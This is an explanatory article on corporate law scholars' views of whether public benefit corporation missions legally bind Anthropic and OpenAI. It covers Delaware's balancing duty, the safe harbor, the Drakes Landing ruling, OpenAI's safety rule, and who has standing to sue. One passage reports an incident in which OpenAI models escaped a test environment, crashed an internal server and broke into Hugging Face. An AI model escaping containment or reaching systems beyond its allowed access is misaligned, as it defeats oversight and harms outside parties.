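# Whether public benefit corporation missions bind AI companies: the views of corporate law scholars

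## What a public benefit corporation is, and how Anthropic and OpenAI use the form

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter, the founding document it files with the state, names a public benefit. Its directors must weigh that benefit alongside stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a PBC under Delaware law. So is OpenAI Group PBC, which runs ChatGPT and has a nonprofit parent. Each company's stated benefit is roughly that advanced AI should turn out well for humanity.

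Corporate law scholars disagree about whether those words oblige either company to do anything. The words might constrain directors, so that ignoring humanity's interests to improve a quarter's results would break the law. Or they might be closer to a permission, allowing directors to put the mission first when they want to, with little consequence when they don't.

Delaware added the form to its corporation statute in 2013, and more than 40 states now have some version of it. People often confuse it with the "B Corp" label, a certification that the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies of any legal type. There is no good count of PBCs. *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law*, an annual survey from the Grunin Center at NYU School of Law, confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations nationwide from public records. The researchers found no public list for Delaware, which they expect is one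 of the main hubs. Few PBCs have listed shares, and those that do, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI, so there is little experience to draw on.

### What changes when a company becomes a PBC

In an ordinary corporation, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, as Anthropic pointed out in 2023 when it explained why it wanted something different. Only stockholders have these rights, and directors often receive part of their pay in shares, so all the pressure on directors is to serve the stockholders' financial interests.

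Under Delaware law, too, directors of an ordinary corporation may spend money on workers, customers or a good cause only as a means to stockholder value, sooner or later. The usual example is *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 Delaware Court of Chancery decision. The people running Craigslist, the classified ads site, had adopted a defensive share plan against eBay, a minority stockholder, and argued that they were protecting the site's culture of community service. The court struck the plan down, holding that directors of a for-profit company could not defend such a plan with a policy that openly aimed at something other than the company's value to its stockholders.

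This rule constrains directors less in daily business than it might seem to. A director who wants to spend more on safety can nearly always argue that safety is good for the brand, and Delaware judges rarely second-guess that reasoning. The rule does constrain directors when somebody offers to buy the company. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report (Ortutay, 2026), quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, on the sale of Twitter. Elon Musk's 2022 offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, on Gadinis's account, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong man to police a public forum. Directors of a PBC in the same position could also weigh the public's interests.

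Under the key rule, the balancing requirement in section 365(a) of the Delaware statute, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. The statute does not assign weights to these interests or limit who counts as materially affected. For OpenAI, which claimed more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in late 2025, that group could include a large part of the world's population.

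In 2023 Anthropic wrote that Delaware law "expressly permits" its directors to balance these interests, and described the result as "legal latitude". The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, uses the phrase "required to balance" instead. The later wording is closer to the statute, which makes balancing a duty. But "latitude" wasn't wrong, because a duty to balance without set weights leaves directors a lot of room, and a companion provision, the safe harbor, protects most decisions they make with care and without a personal stake.

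The statute also requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its stated benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board sets the objectives, picks the standards for measuring progress, supplies the facts and assesses its own success. Unless the charter requires more, the company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider audit it.

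That is a weak check if the board's own idea of public benefit is mistaken. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. Gadinis is more hopeful about publicly traded companies. He expects investors to ask a lot of questions and companies to answer them, partly because securities law requires it and partly to win trust. If he is right, a stock market listing will lead a PBC to disclose more about its conduct than the PBC statute does. Private companies face much less pressure to disclose.

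### The two stated benefits

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) quotes charter wording under which Anthropic is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 charter referred to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" instead of its long-term benefit.

Both versions give directors little guidance. Holding back a powerful model could count as responsible development, but so could releasing it, since Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety research depends on building frontier models and that commercial success helps pay for them. The charter doesn't specify how directors should weigh the benefit against returns, so they must rely on the statute's three interests and their own judgment.

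OpenAI's mission is just as broad. It is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which the company describes as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", will "benefit all of humanity". Unlike Anthropic's charter, OpenAI's requires directors to put the mission ahead of returns on questions of safety and security.

### Who owns OpenAI and who picks its directors

OpenAI started as a nonprofit about a decade ago and had set up for-profit affiliates by 2019. In 2024 it announced plans to lift its limits on investors' profits to raise billions more. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, the first plan was to leave the nonprofit obligations to a large charitable foundation and run the business as a typical for-profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. In the October 2025 restructuring,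 the original nonprofit instead continued as the OpenAI Foundation, and the business moved into OpenAI Group PBC. Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, approved, and called the PBC "a clear and durable vehicle" for goals beyond shareholder gains.

The Foundation owns 26% of the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still gave that figure in November 2026. Microsoft held about 27% in November 2025, a stake it then valued at $135 billion, but any shares OpenAI has issued since would have reduced that percentage. SoftBank, employees and other investors hold the rest.

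On those numbers, the Foundation isn't the largest stockholder, but it controls the company through a separate power to appoint every director. The investors who own roughly three quarters of OpenAI elect none of them. Members of the Foundation's own board choose their successors, and many of them also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that for people on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

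OpenAI has not listed its shares. It filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*), but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year, citing AI safety and alignment (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). Aprill complains that it is "really hard to know" how well a company like OpenAI is governed, because the law requires it to publish so little.

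### Who owns Anthropic and who picks its directors

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The next day, the company announced that it had closed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the whole company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), so buyers in the offering got about 6% of it.

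They did not get 6% of the votes. Anthropic has five classes of stock, which Lichtenberg (2026) described in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* when the company filed its S-1 in October.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
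| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| F | One share, held by a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the trust's directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, together a little under a tenth of the company. Their voting majority comes from the single Class F share, which keeps 50.1% of the vote even if Anthropic issues new stock or the founders give away nearly everything else (each has pledged to donate 80%). It applies to almost every stockholder vote, including the election of every director the trust doesn't pick. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the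 same proportions as those of Class A holders. Otherwise, Anthropic warned investors, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely.

Anthropic's big partners have invested in the company but have no ordinary vote. Amazon has also agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

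The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the part of Anthropic's structure built for the mission. It has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company, and its purpose under Delaware trust law is the same as Anthropic's. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, and the trustees have elected their successors since. In October 2026, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained from the original five. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was empty. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September.

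On Ortutay's reading of the listing documents, the trust elects three of the board's seven directors by itself, and the other stockholders, in practice the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie. But that appointment needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay reports the founders will probably control.

On the cover of the S-1, Anthropic wrote more simply that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the directors. The two accounts are consistent if the seventh seat counts as one of the trust's seats but is subject to a condition. In many descriptions, including Stokel-Walker's on the day trading began, the trust still chooses four of the seven directors. That matches the board before the listing, as loops described it in early October, when common stockholders elected two directors, preferred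 stockholders one and the trust four. If Ortutay is right, the trust now has three secure seats, and its majority depends on a person whom the founders can probably reject.

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the chain of appointments leads up to a small group that picks its own members. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard think this is nearly unique. Their paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) calls such people "mission guardians", meaning self-appointed individuals who can override investors for the sake of a mission. They know of only one earlier case, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. They also point out that a guardian may owe legal duties to the company and, indirectly, to its investors, yet answer to nobody in practice because no investor can replace the guardian. Likewise, a director may owe a duty to humanity and answer to nobody in practice. How far a stated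 mission binds either company therefore depends on what the duty to balance requires of directors, who can sue when they breach it, and who controls the board.

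## How far the duty to balance binds directors

Suppose the board of a PBC that develops AI is deciding whether to release a new model. Management expects the model to earn billions of dollars in its first year. The safety team has objected in writing because it hasn't finished testing whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and it wants three more months. The directors read the objection, argue about it for an hour and vote to release the model anyway. The release breaks no other law.

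Whether directors have breached their duties depends mainly on section 365 of the Delaware Code's subchapter on public benefit corporations, which contains the duty to balance and the rules that make it less strict.

### One release decision, step by step

When directors decide whether to release a model that might harm people, section 365(a) requires them to balance three interests. The stockholders gain from a release. Among the people materially affected, customers who want the model also gain, but anyone it harms loses. The public benefit in the charter, if it is as broad as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, could support either decision, so directors who balance these interests honestly could well vote to release.

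Under the safe harbor in section 365(b), a director's balancing decision satisfies the director's duties to the company and its stockholders if the director was informed and had no personal interest in the outcome, and if the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe this as a statutory version of the business judgment rule, the courts' practice of deferring to directors who decide carefully and without a conflict.

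Under that rule, a plaintiff who claims the directors were uninformed must show gross negligence, which is hard if the directors read the objection and argued about it. The safety team's memo would even help the directors in court, as proof that they knew about the risk. They would be in more trouble if they had looked only at a sales forecast and never asked what the safety team thought.

Under section 365(c), owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision unless it would also do so at an ordinary corporation. Each Anthropic founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price, but a founder on the board could vote for a lucrative release without losing the safe harbor merely because of those shares.

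The third test is the easiest to pass. The first court to apply it treated it as a test for waste, which occurs when a company gives something up and gets nothing back. A profitable model would pass, because on that reading the test ignores losses to everyone outside the company. The statute's wording is broader, and a judge might rely on it in a case about a truly reckless release, but so far no judge has.

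Directors who fail one of these tests because they never looked at the safety evidence would probably still not have to pay damages. Section 102(b)(7) of the corporation statute allows a charter to include an exculpation clause, which frees directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Such clauses are customary, and OpenAI's charter has one. A plaintiff would therefore want to argue that the failure to balance was bad faith. But under Section 365(c), without a conflict of interest, a failure to balance counts as neither bad faith nor disloyalty for this purpose, unless the charter provides otherwise.

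Exculpation shields directors only from monetary damages, so a court could still order the company to change course. But such an order would accomplish little if the model has already been on the market for a year when the judge rules.

The same rules also protect directors who side with the safety team, shelve the model and give up the billions. At an ordinary corporation, the legal principle would at least favor stockholders who objected. In *James McRitchie v. Mark Zuckerberg, et al*, a Meta stockholder argued that directors should consider the harm a company does to the wider economy, because most stockholders own shares in many companies and suffer from that harm. Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) dismissed the suit, holding that Delaware directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company. He added that people who want a different rule can write it into a charter.

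A PBC already has a different rule. Its directors can shelve the model after reading the safety report and the revenue forecast, and the safe harbor covers them if they have no personal stake. The lost revenue is not waste, because the company has reduced a risk that bears directly on its stated benefit. The law would thus protect both the board that released the model and the board that shelved it.

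### Drakes Landing

Lawyers had to work all this out from the statute's text until July 29, 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery issued the first decision on the duties of PBC directors, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. Glover and Korn (2026), two lawyers at Gibson Dunn, give the fullest account in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*.

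The company in the case, MPower Financing, lends money to international students who want to study in the United States. In early 2025 it was running out of cash. Its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million by January 31, and an attempt to raise equity had failed. One day before the deadline, two of its lenders offered $20 million in new financing. The two lenders already held about $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5% of its common stock, and one of them, Tilden Park, had two designees on the board.

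In return, the lenders wanted the option to convert their old debt into stock, at a price eventually set at $2.25 a share. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in the previous round, in 2021. Full conversion would raise the lenders' stake in the company from about 25% to nearly 85%.

The board approved the outline of the deal on January 31, with Tilden Park's designees abstaining, and handed the matter to a committee of three independent directors. The committee hired its own lawyers and financial adviser and looked for better offers. In mid-March, holders of more than half the stock objected in writing and demanded a stockholder vote, which MPower's counsel and chief executive had also recommended. The committee approved the deal on March 28 without one. Stockholders with roughly 30% of the company sued the committee members for breach of duty and the lenders for helping them.

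The plaintiffs relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court case that requires directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation to seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty. In a passage that the law firm Reed Smith quotes, Cook wrote that a duty to maximize the sale price "would be inconsistent with" the requirement to weigh other interests too. Even the plaintiffs had conceded that *Revlon* would need some modification.

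*Revlon* also requires judges to review a sale more closely, asking whether the directors acted reasonably instead of deferring to them. Cook suggested that a version of this review, which he called "PBC enhanced scrutiny", might survive for PBCs. A court would ask whether the directors' balancing of the three interests fell outside the range of reasonableness. He left open whether that standard applies, but said the complaint would almost certainly have failed under it.

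Cook dismissed the case under the safe harbor. To avoid dismissal, the plaintiffs had to allege facts suggesting that the committee failed one of the three tests. They conceded that the committee members were disinterested and that they could not allege gross negligence, and they didn't try to allege waste. Their remaining complaint was that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better price. Cook suggested that this would not be enough even under closer scrutiny, because PBC directors have to inform themselves about all three interests and the plaintiffs had challenged only how well the committee informed itself about one.

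The claim that the lenders assisted a breach also failed. The safe harbor deems a director's duties satisfied, so there was no breach to assist. An investor who pressed an AI company's board to release a model early could use the same defense if the board's decision qualified for the safe harbor.

The case is therefore a much better guide to suits by stockholders who want more money than to suits over a board that neglects its mission. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco point out in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the plaintiffs' main allegations concerned stockholders' financial interests. The complaint did not center on harm to MPower's students. Late in the case, the plaintiffs argued for the first time in a brief that the committee had done no balancing at all, but they gave no supporting facts. Cook noted twice that they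 could have used their right to inspect company records before suing.

A better-prepared plaintiff might get further with records showing that a board had approved a release without ever discussing the safety team's objection. A judge would then have to decide what "informed" means for a PBC, a question Cook left open. Damages would still be hard to win. Cook observed in a footnote that section 365(c) seemed to rule out treating the committee's alleged failure to balance as bad faith, though the defendants hadn't raised the point. He also noted that the statute does not specify whose conflict of interest would remove that protection. This could matter a lot at an AI company, because if one conflicted director is enough, a plaintiff has a way around exculpation at any board with a member who stands to gain personally from a deal.

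Glover and Korn warn against reading too much into the decision. Cook ruled on a complaint before hearing any evidence, and a higher court could disagree with him.

### Permission or obligation

Anthropic's phrase "legal latitude" fits what Cook held. In 2023, the company gave the example of deciding whether to deploy a particular AI system. A court decision now also supports Gadinis's point about the Twitter sale, that the directors of a PBC could have turned Musk down.

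The same safe harbor would have protected the directors if they had looked into the effects on users, found them uncertain and sold at a large premium. Gadinis's example shows that the form removes a legal obstacle for directors who already want to protect the public, but the form does little to constrain other directors.

Fried and Reiter use numbers to show how weak the obligation is. Directors could weight the three interests equally, so that profit counts for 33%, or they could give profit 20% and the other two 40% each. Nothing in Delaware law specifies which is right, and *Drakes Landing* did not change that. Fried and Reiter call the safe harbor "a very low bar", since a decision meets it if one rational person would approve.

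They make this argument on behalf of investors, who in their view cannot count on PBC duties to protect profits. But directors could equally give profit 80% of the weight and split the rest among the other interests. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, two American corporate law professors, also doubt that the PBC form changes how companies behave.

The duty to balance presumably sets some minimum. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance, and a board that recorded in its minutes that the mission counted for nothing would be refusing to do so. The Craigslist directors lost in 2010 largely because they were so open about putting something else ahead of stockholder value. A PBC board could make the opposite mistake by openly disregarding its mission, but any competent lawyer would stop it.

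Lawyers who advise boards insist that the duty is real. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote on the day of the decision that PBC directors "can and must" balance, and that the form is "not a free pass". But its practical advice is to be clear about what the interests are and to keep a record that the directors considered them. Greco and Guarnera recommend much the same. Directors who have to put safety objections on the record may find them harder to ignore. Still, the obligation is to follow a process, and a board that follows it properly can release the model.

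Anthropic similarly wrote in 2023 that PBC status does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders, or align their incentives with the public's. It gave this as the reason for creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### OpenAI's rule for safety and security

OpenAI's charter goes further than the statute. On "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", its directors "must solely consider the Mission" and may not consider stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. The attorneys general of Delaware and California required this before allowing the 2025 restructuring. Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service, listed it among the commitments Delaware's attorney general had secured.

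The rule replaces balancing with a single objective. The charter describes the rule as a balance the company has already struck. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI ties it to section 141(a) of the corporation statute, which lets a charter change how a board exercises its powers. Laster pointed to that section in the Meta case as one way to tailor directors' duties. The rule therefore has a respectable legal basis, though no court has yet applied it.

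The rule's scope is much less clear. Under the memorandum, it covers everything the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does in that role, and the company board's decisions on the same matters. That comes close to defining safety as whatever the committee works on. The rule surely covers releasing a risky model, but it is harder to say whether it covers the computing budget for safety research or a launch date that leaves less time for testing.

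Fried and Reiter expect the rule to apply widely, because so many AI projects raise some safety question. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the campaign group Not For Private Gain welcomed the rule but regretted that it doesn't explicitly cover other areas where profit and mission can conflict, such as lobbying. In a 2026 update, the group noted that OpenAI had still not explained publicly how it interprets "safety and security".

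The company's board makes the first judgment about what falls under the rule. The Foundation's committee then has what the memorandum calls "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. It can halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had caused delays on other occasions. This is decent evidence that the committee has some effect, but OpenAI has not published the details or the 2024 document that sets out the committee's powers.

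An incident in July 2026 exposed another gap. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, the models had crashed one of OpenAI's internal servers on July 4, and the company patched the server and resumed the tests three days later. The group treats choices like this as what the rule was meant to govern. But the rule's text only tells the board of directors what to consider, so it is doubtful that the rule applies when employees restart a test and the question never reaches the board or the committee.

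Even when it does apply, directors can still consider revenue as a means to the mission. If the board from the start of this section were OpenAI's, it could not release the model for the sake of stockholders' profit, but it could do so because humanity benefits from wide access or because the income will pay for safer systems later. Directors of ordinary corporations can similarly justify good works as a means to profit. It would be hard to prove that OpenAI's directors had another motive unless the board's minutes were unusually frank.

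The charter also provides that directors who follow the mission-only rule satisfy their duties by doing so, and that neither they nor the company's officers have "any liability whatsoever" for complying with it or "facilitating compliance". Investors who lost billions because the board shelved a model would have almost no claim. Fried and Reiter note that one could read "facilitating" very broadly.

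The immunity does not cover directors who break the rule, for example by deciding a safety question based on a sales target. They would have to rely on the statute, which may not protect them. The safe harbor applies to decisions that involve balancing, which this rule forbids. Section 365(c) excuses a failure to balance but does not mention violations of a separate charter requirement. A plaintiff could plausibly argue that a knowing violation is bad faith, which exculpation does not cover. The directors could plausibly answer that the charter describes the rule as a result of balancing, so the usual protections apply.

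### Goldblatt's "inverted" statute

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, Andrew Goldblatt of UCLA argues that OpenAI has used the PBC form backwards. He says Delaware designed the form for profit-seeking companies that wanted to add a social purpose. For those companies profit is the baseline, and the safe harbor protects directors who depart from it. OpenAI was a mission-driven organization that adopted the form to make profit legitimate. Its baseline was the mission, so the safe harbor now protects directors who depart from the mission to pursue profit.

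In Goldblatt's view, this causes two other problems. Exculpation shields directors from liability for the decisions that a mission-controlled company most needs to police. Courts also have no benchmark for judging whether directors balanced properly, because the mission is diffuse and profit is now a legitimate aim.

OpenAI's history supports the argument. Before the restructuring, it told investors in its old operating company that the duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that they might view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Now the mission takes precedence only on safety and security. OpenAI's directors may balance the mission against profit when they decide on prices, advertising or lobbying, and the statute protects them if they favor profit.

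The safety and security rule is the best answer to Goldblatt's objection because, at least on paper, it restores the mission as the baseline for the decisions that could do the most damage. Its immunity protects only directors who stick to the mission in those decisions.

"Inverted" also makes the problem sound more specific to OpenAI than it is. Anthropic never had a mission-first structure, yet its directors have the same safe harbor if they put revenue ahead of caution. The statute protects directors at every PBC, whether they favor profit or the mission. OpenAI differs because it once had a stricter duty and gave most of it up.

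Goldblatt's point about benchmarks is harder to answer, because it applies even under the safety and security rule. Telling directors to consider only the benefit of humanity rules out one bad reason for releasing a dangerous model, but it doesn't give a judge a way to tell whether the release was good for humanity.

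## Who can go to court over the mission

A judge can consider whether directors respected a mission only if someone sues, and the plaintiff must have standing, the legal right to bring that claim. Hardly any of the people OpenAI and Anthropic promise to benefit have standing.

### Stockholders

Directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, so stockholders are the natural plaintiffs. Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, plaintiffs suing to enforce the balancing requirement must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, plaintiffs need only the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. The $2 million threshold therefore applies at any listed PBC worth more than $100 million.

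In Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), the ownership threshold covered only derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf. One could therefore argue that someone with a single share could sue in their own name. The current text rules out that argument by also covering "any other type of action."

Anthropic's listing greatly reduced the stake needed to sue. Its last private funding round valued it at about $965 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Confidential S-1 for Potential 2026 IPO*, so a 2% stake was worth about $19.3 billion. No founder could have sued alone, since each owns well under 2%. Now $2 million in shares is enough. That was about 24,100 shares at the offering price of $83, and about 20,600 at the first day's closing price of just over $97, reported by Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Forty people with $50,000 in shares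 each could sue together.

OpenAI has no listed shares, so the 2% rule still applies. At the $800 billion valuation mentioned in Elon Musk's lawsuit, a plaintiff would need $16 billion of stock. The OpenAI Foundation owns more than that, and it is the only big stockholder whose purpose is the mission. But it can replace the company's directors instead of suing, and many of the people who would have to authorize a suit would also be defendants.

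The lower threshold lets Anthropic's stockholders sue, but their claim is weak. The safe harbor still protects informed directors with no personal stake, and exculpation still makes damages unlikely. These protections also make it harder to bring the suit in the first place. In a derivative suit, a stockholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be futile because too many directors couldn't judge the matter fairly. Stockholders often try to show futility by arguing that the directors themselves face a serious risk of liability. Directors with this much protection seldom face that risk, so a judge will often leave the decision about suing to the board that approved the release.

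Section 327 also generally requires a derivative plaintiff to have owned stock when the directors made the decision. An activist group therefore can't read about a reckless release, buy $2 million of shares and then bring a derivative suit over it.

A suit would be most likely to accomplish something if it sought an order stopping a release and the plaintiffs already had the board's minutes. Stockholders with a proper purpose can ask to inspect such records without meeting the section 367 threshold. But they would still have to learn about the release in time, and companies don't usually announce disputed safety decisions beforehand.

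Investors who care mostly about returns can also sue under section 367. The balancing requirement includes stockholders' financial interests, so a hedge fund with $2 million of Anthropic stock could sue because the board had shelved a model. Such investors surely outnumber people who would buy shares for humanity's sake. The listing may therefore have made it easier to challenge Anthropic for being too cautious than for being too reckless.

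In a May 2025 letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Not For Private Gain (2025) called a PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless in practice". The letter said that only significant stockholders could enforce the obligation, and that none had done so in any reported case. Michael Dorff of UCLA, who has written a book about PBCs, signed the letter. A court has since ruled on the balancing requirement in *Drakes Landing*, but the plaintiffs in that case wanted a better price for the company.

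### Users, employees and the public

Directors must weigh the interests of everyone the company materially affects, but under section 365(b) they owe no duty "to any person" on account of those interests or of the public benefit. So a ChatGPT user can't sue OpenAI's directors for failing to balance these interests, and neither can an Anthropic researcher whose safety warning the board ignored. An employee who owns enough stock can sue, but only as a stockholder.

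There is a good reason for this bar. If a company's stated benefit is to humanity, almost anyone could otherwise claim that the directors' poor balancing of interests had harmed them, and directors might face suits over the same model from people who wanted it and people who feared it. But the bar leaves enforcement to investors, whose interests are the most likely to conflict with the public's.

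The bar covers only duties that come from the PBC provisions. Someone injured by a model can still sue the company for negligence or for selling a defective product. They could bring the same claims against an ordinary corporation, so the mission adds nothing to their case.

### The attorneys general

State attorneys general are potential enforcers of OpenAI's mission, but not of Anthropic's. A charity has no stockholders, and the public it serves is usually too scattered to sue, so state attorneys general act on the public's behalf. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity". California's attorney general has authority over the nonprofit because its assets are in that state.

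Both used this authority to bargain over the 2025 restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plan for more than a year, with her own outside lawyers and financial adviser. On October 28, 2025, she issued a statement of no objection, and OpenAI accepted a list of conditions in return. Besides the safety and security rule, they include these:

- The company must have the same mission as the Foundation.
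- The Foundation gets access to the company's research, models and employees.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board.
- The attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed the separate memorandum with OpenAI. In it, OpenAI also commits to use charitable assets for their intended purpose and to keep operating in California, according to Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*.

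Not For Private Gain counts 20 requirements in the agreements with the two states. Some make monitoring easier. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet with the offices of the attorneys general twice a year, and the company's senior executives must be available at least every quarter. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that narrows the Foundation's rights over the company, including a change of control or a change to the mission.

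Suppose OpenAI released a risky model to meet a sales target. The attorneys general could not sue the company's directors for balancing profit and mission badly because, as the May 2025 letter pointed out, they have no direct authority over a PBC board that puts profit ahead of purpose, unless there is criminal activity. They would have to act against the Foundation's directors instead. They could argue that those directors had breached their duties to the charity if the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee had let the release proceed for commercial reasons, or if the Foundation's board had kept company directors who undermined the mission. Courts can order charity directors to comply with their duties and, in serious cases, remove them.

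The attorneys general could also enforce the agreements themselves. It is much easier to prove that OpenAI failed to give notice of a transaction than that a committee used bad judgment about a model. On pricing or advertising, though, the Foundation's main power is to replace the company's directors, so an attorney general could do little except ask why the Foundation had not replaced them.

In November 2025, the group Not For Private Gain thought the attorneys general had less to oversee than before, because the old nonprofit managed the whole business and the Foundation doesn't. But it thought they might do more oversight in practice, now that they have specific terms to enforce and regular meetings.

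Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", but Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, doubts that attorneys general have the staff to police duties like these. The agreements help only a little. OpenAI has to pay for outside experts when the attorneys general evaluate a transaction that requires notice, but a model release is not that kind of transaction. In a technical dispute over safety, a small office could easily end up relying on OpenAI's own account.

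Anthropic never had a charitable parent, so no attorney general had the same opportunity to negotiate over its structure. If Anthropic's directors neglect the mission, a state can use the laws that apply to every company, such as consumer protection law, but it can't act on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original mission as a co-founder and donor who had given the nonprofit $38 million in its first years. In *Musk v. Altman*, he accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning the nonprofit into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. He claimed breach of charitable trust, the misuse of gifts meant for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment. The sum at stake was $134 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

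Elon Musk lost his suit against OpenAI on May 18, 2026, because he had sued too late. A nine-person advisory jury reached that conclusion in about two hours, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The time limit was three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, as Free Press Journal's *The judge & jury never actually ruled on the merits* explains.

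Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The appeal will be hard to win because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) also reports that Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

The verdict did not settle whether anyone can enforce a PBC's mission. The jurors answered only questions about timing, not whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Even a ruling on the merits would have concerned conditions that Musk said came with his gifts to a nonprofit, years before OpenAI Group PBC existed. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations weren't specific enough to create a charitable trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. That dispute depends on what Musk and the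 founders agreed when he gave the money. A court could resolve it without deciding how a PBC's directors must balance three interests, or who may sue them over how they do so.

A suit like Musk's would also be hard to bring against Anthropic, because its early backers bought shares instead of donating to a charity.

### Enforcing Anthropic's trust

On the plain wording of section 367, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can't sue Anthropic's directors on its own to enforce the balancing requirement. The trust holds a single Class T share, out of roughly 18 billion shares in the company, and can't sell it or profit from it, so the share can hardly have a market value of $2 million.

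The trust could presumably still sue to protect its own rights, for example if Anthropic refused to seat a director the trustees elected. Otherwise it has to rely on its votes. Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

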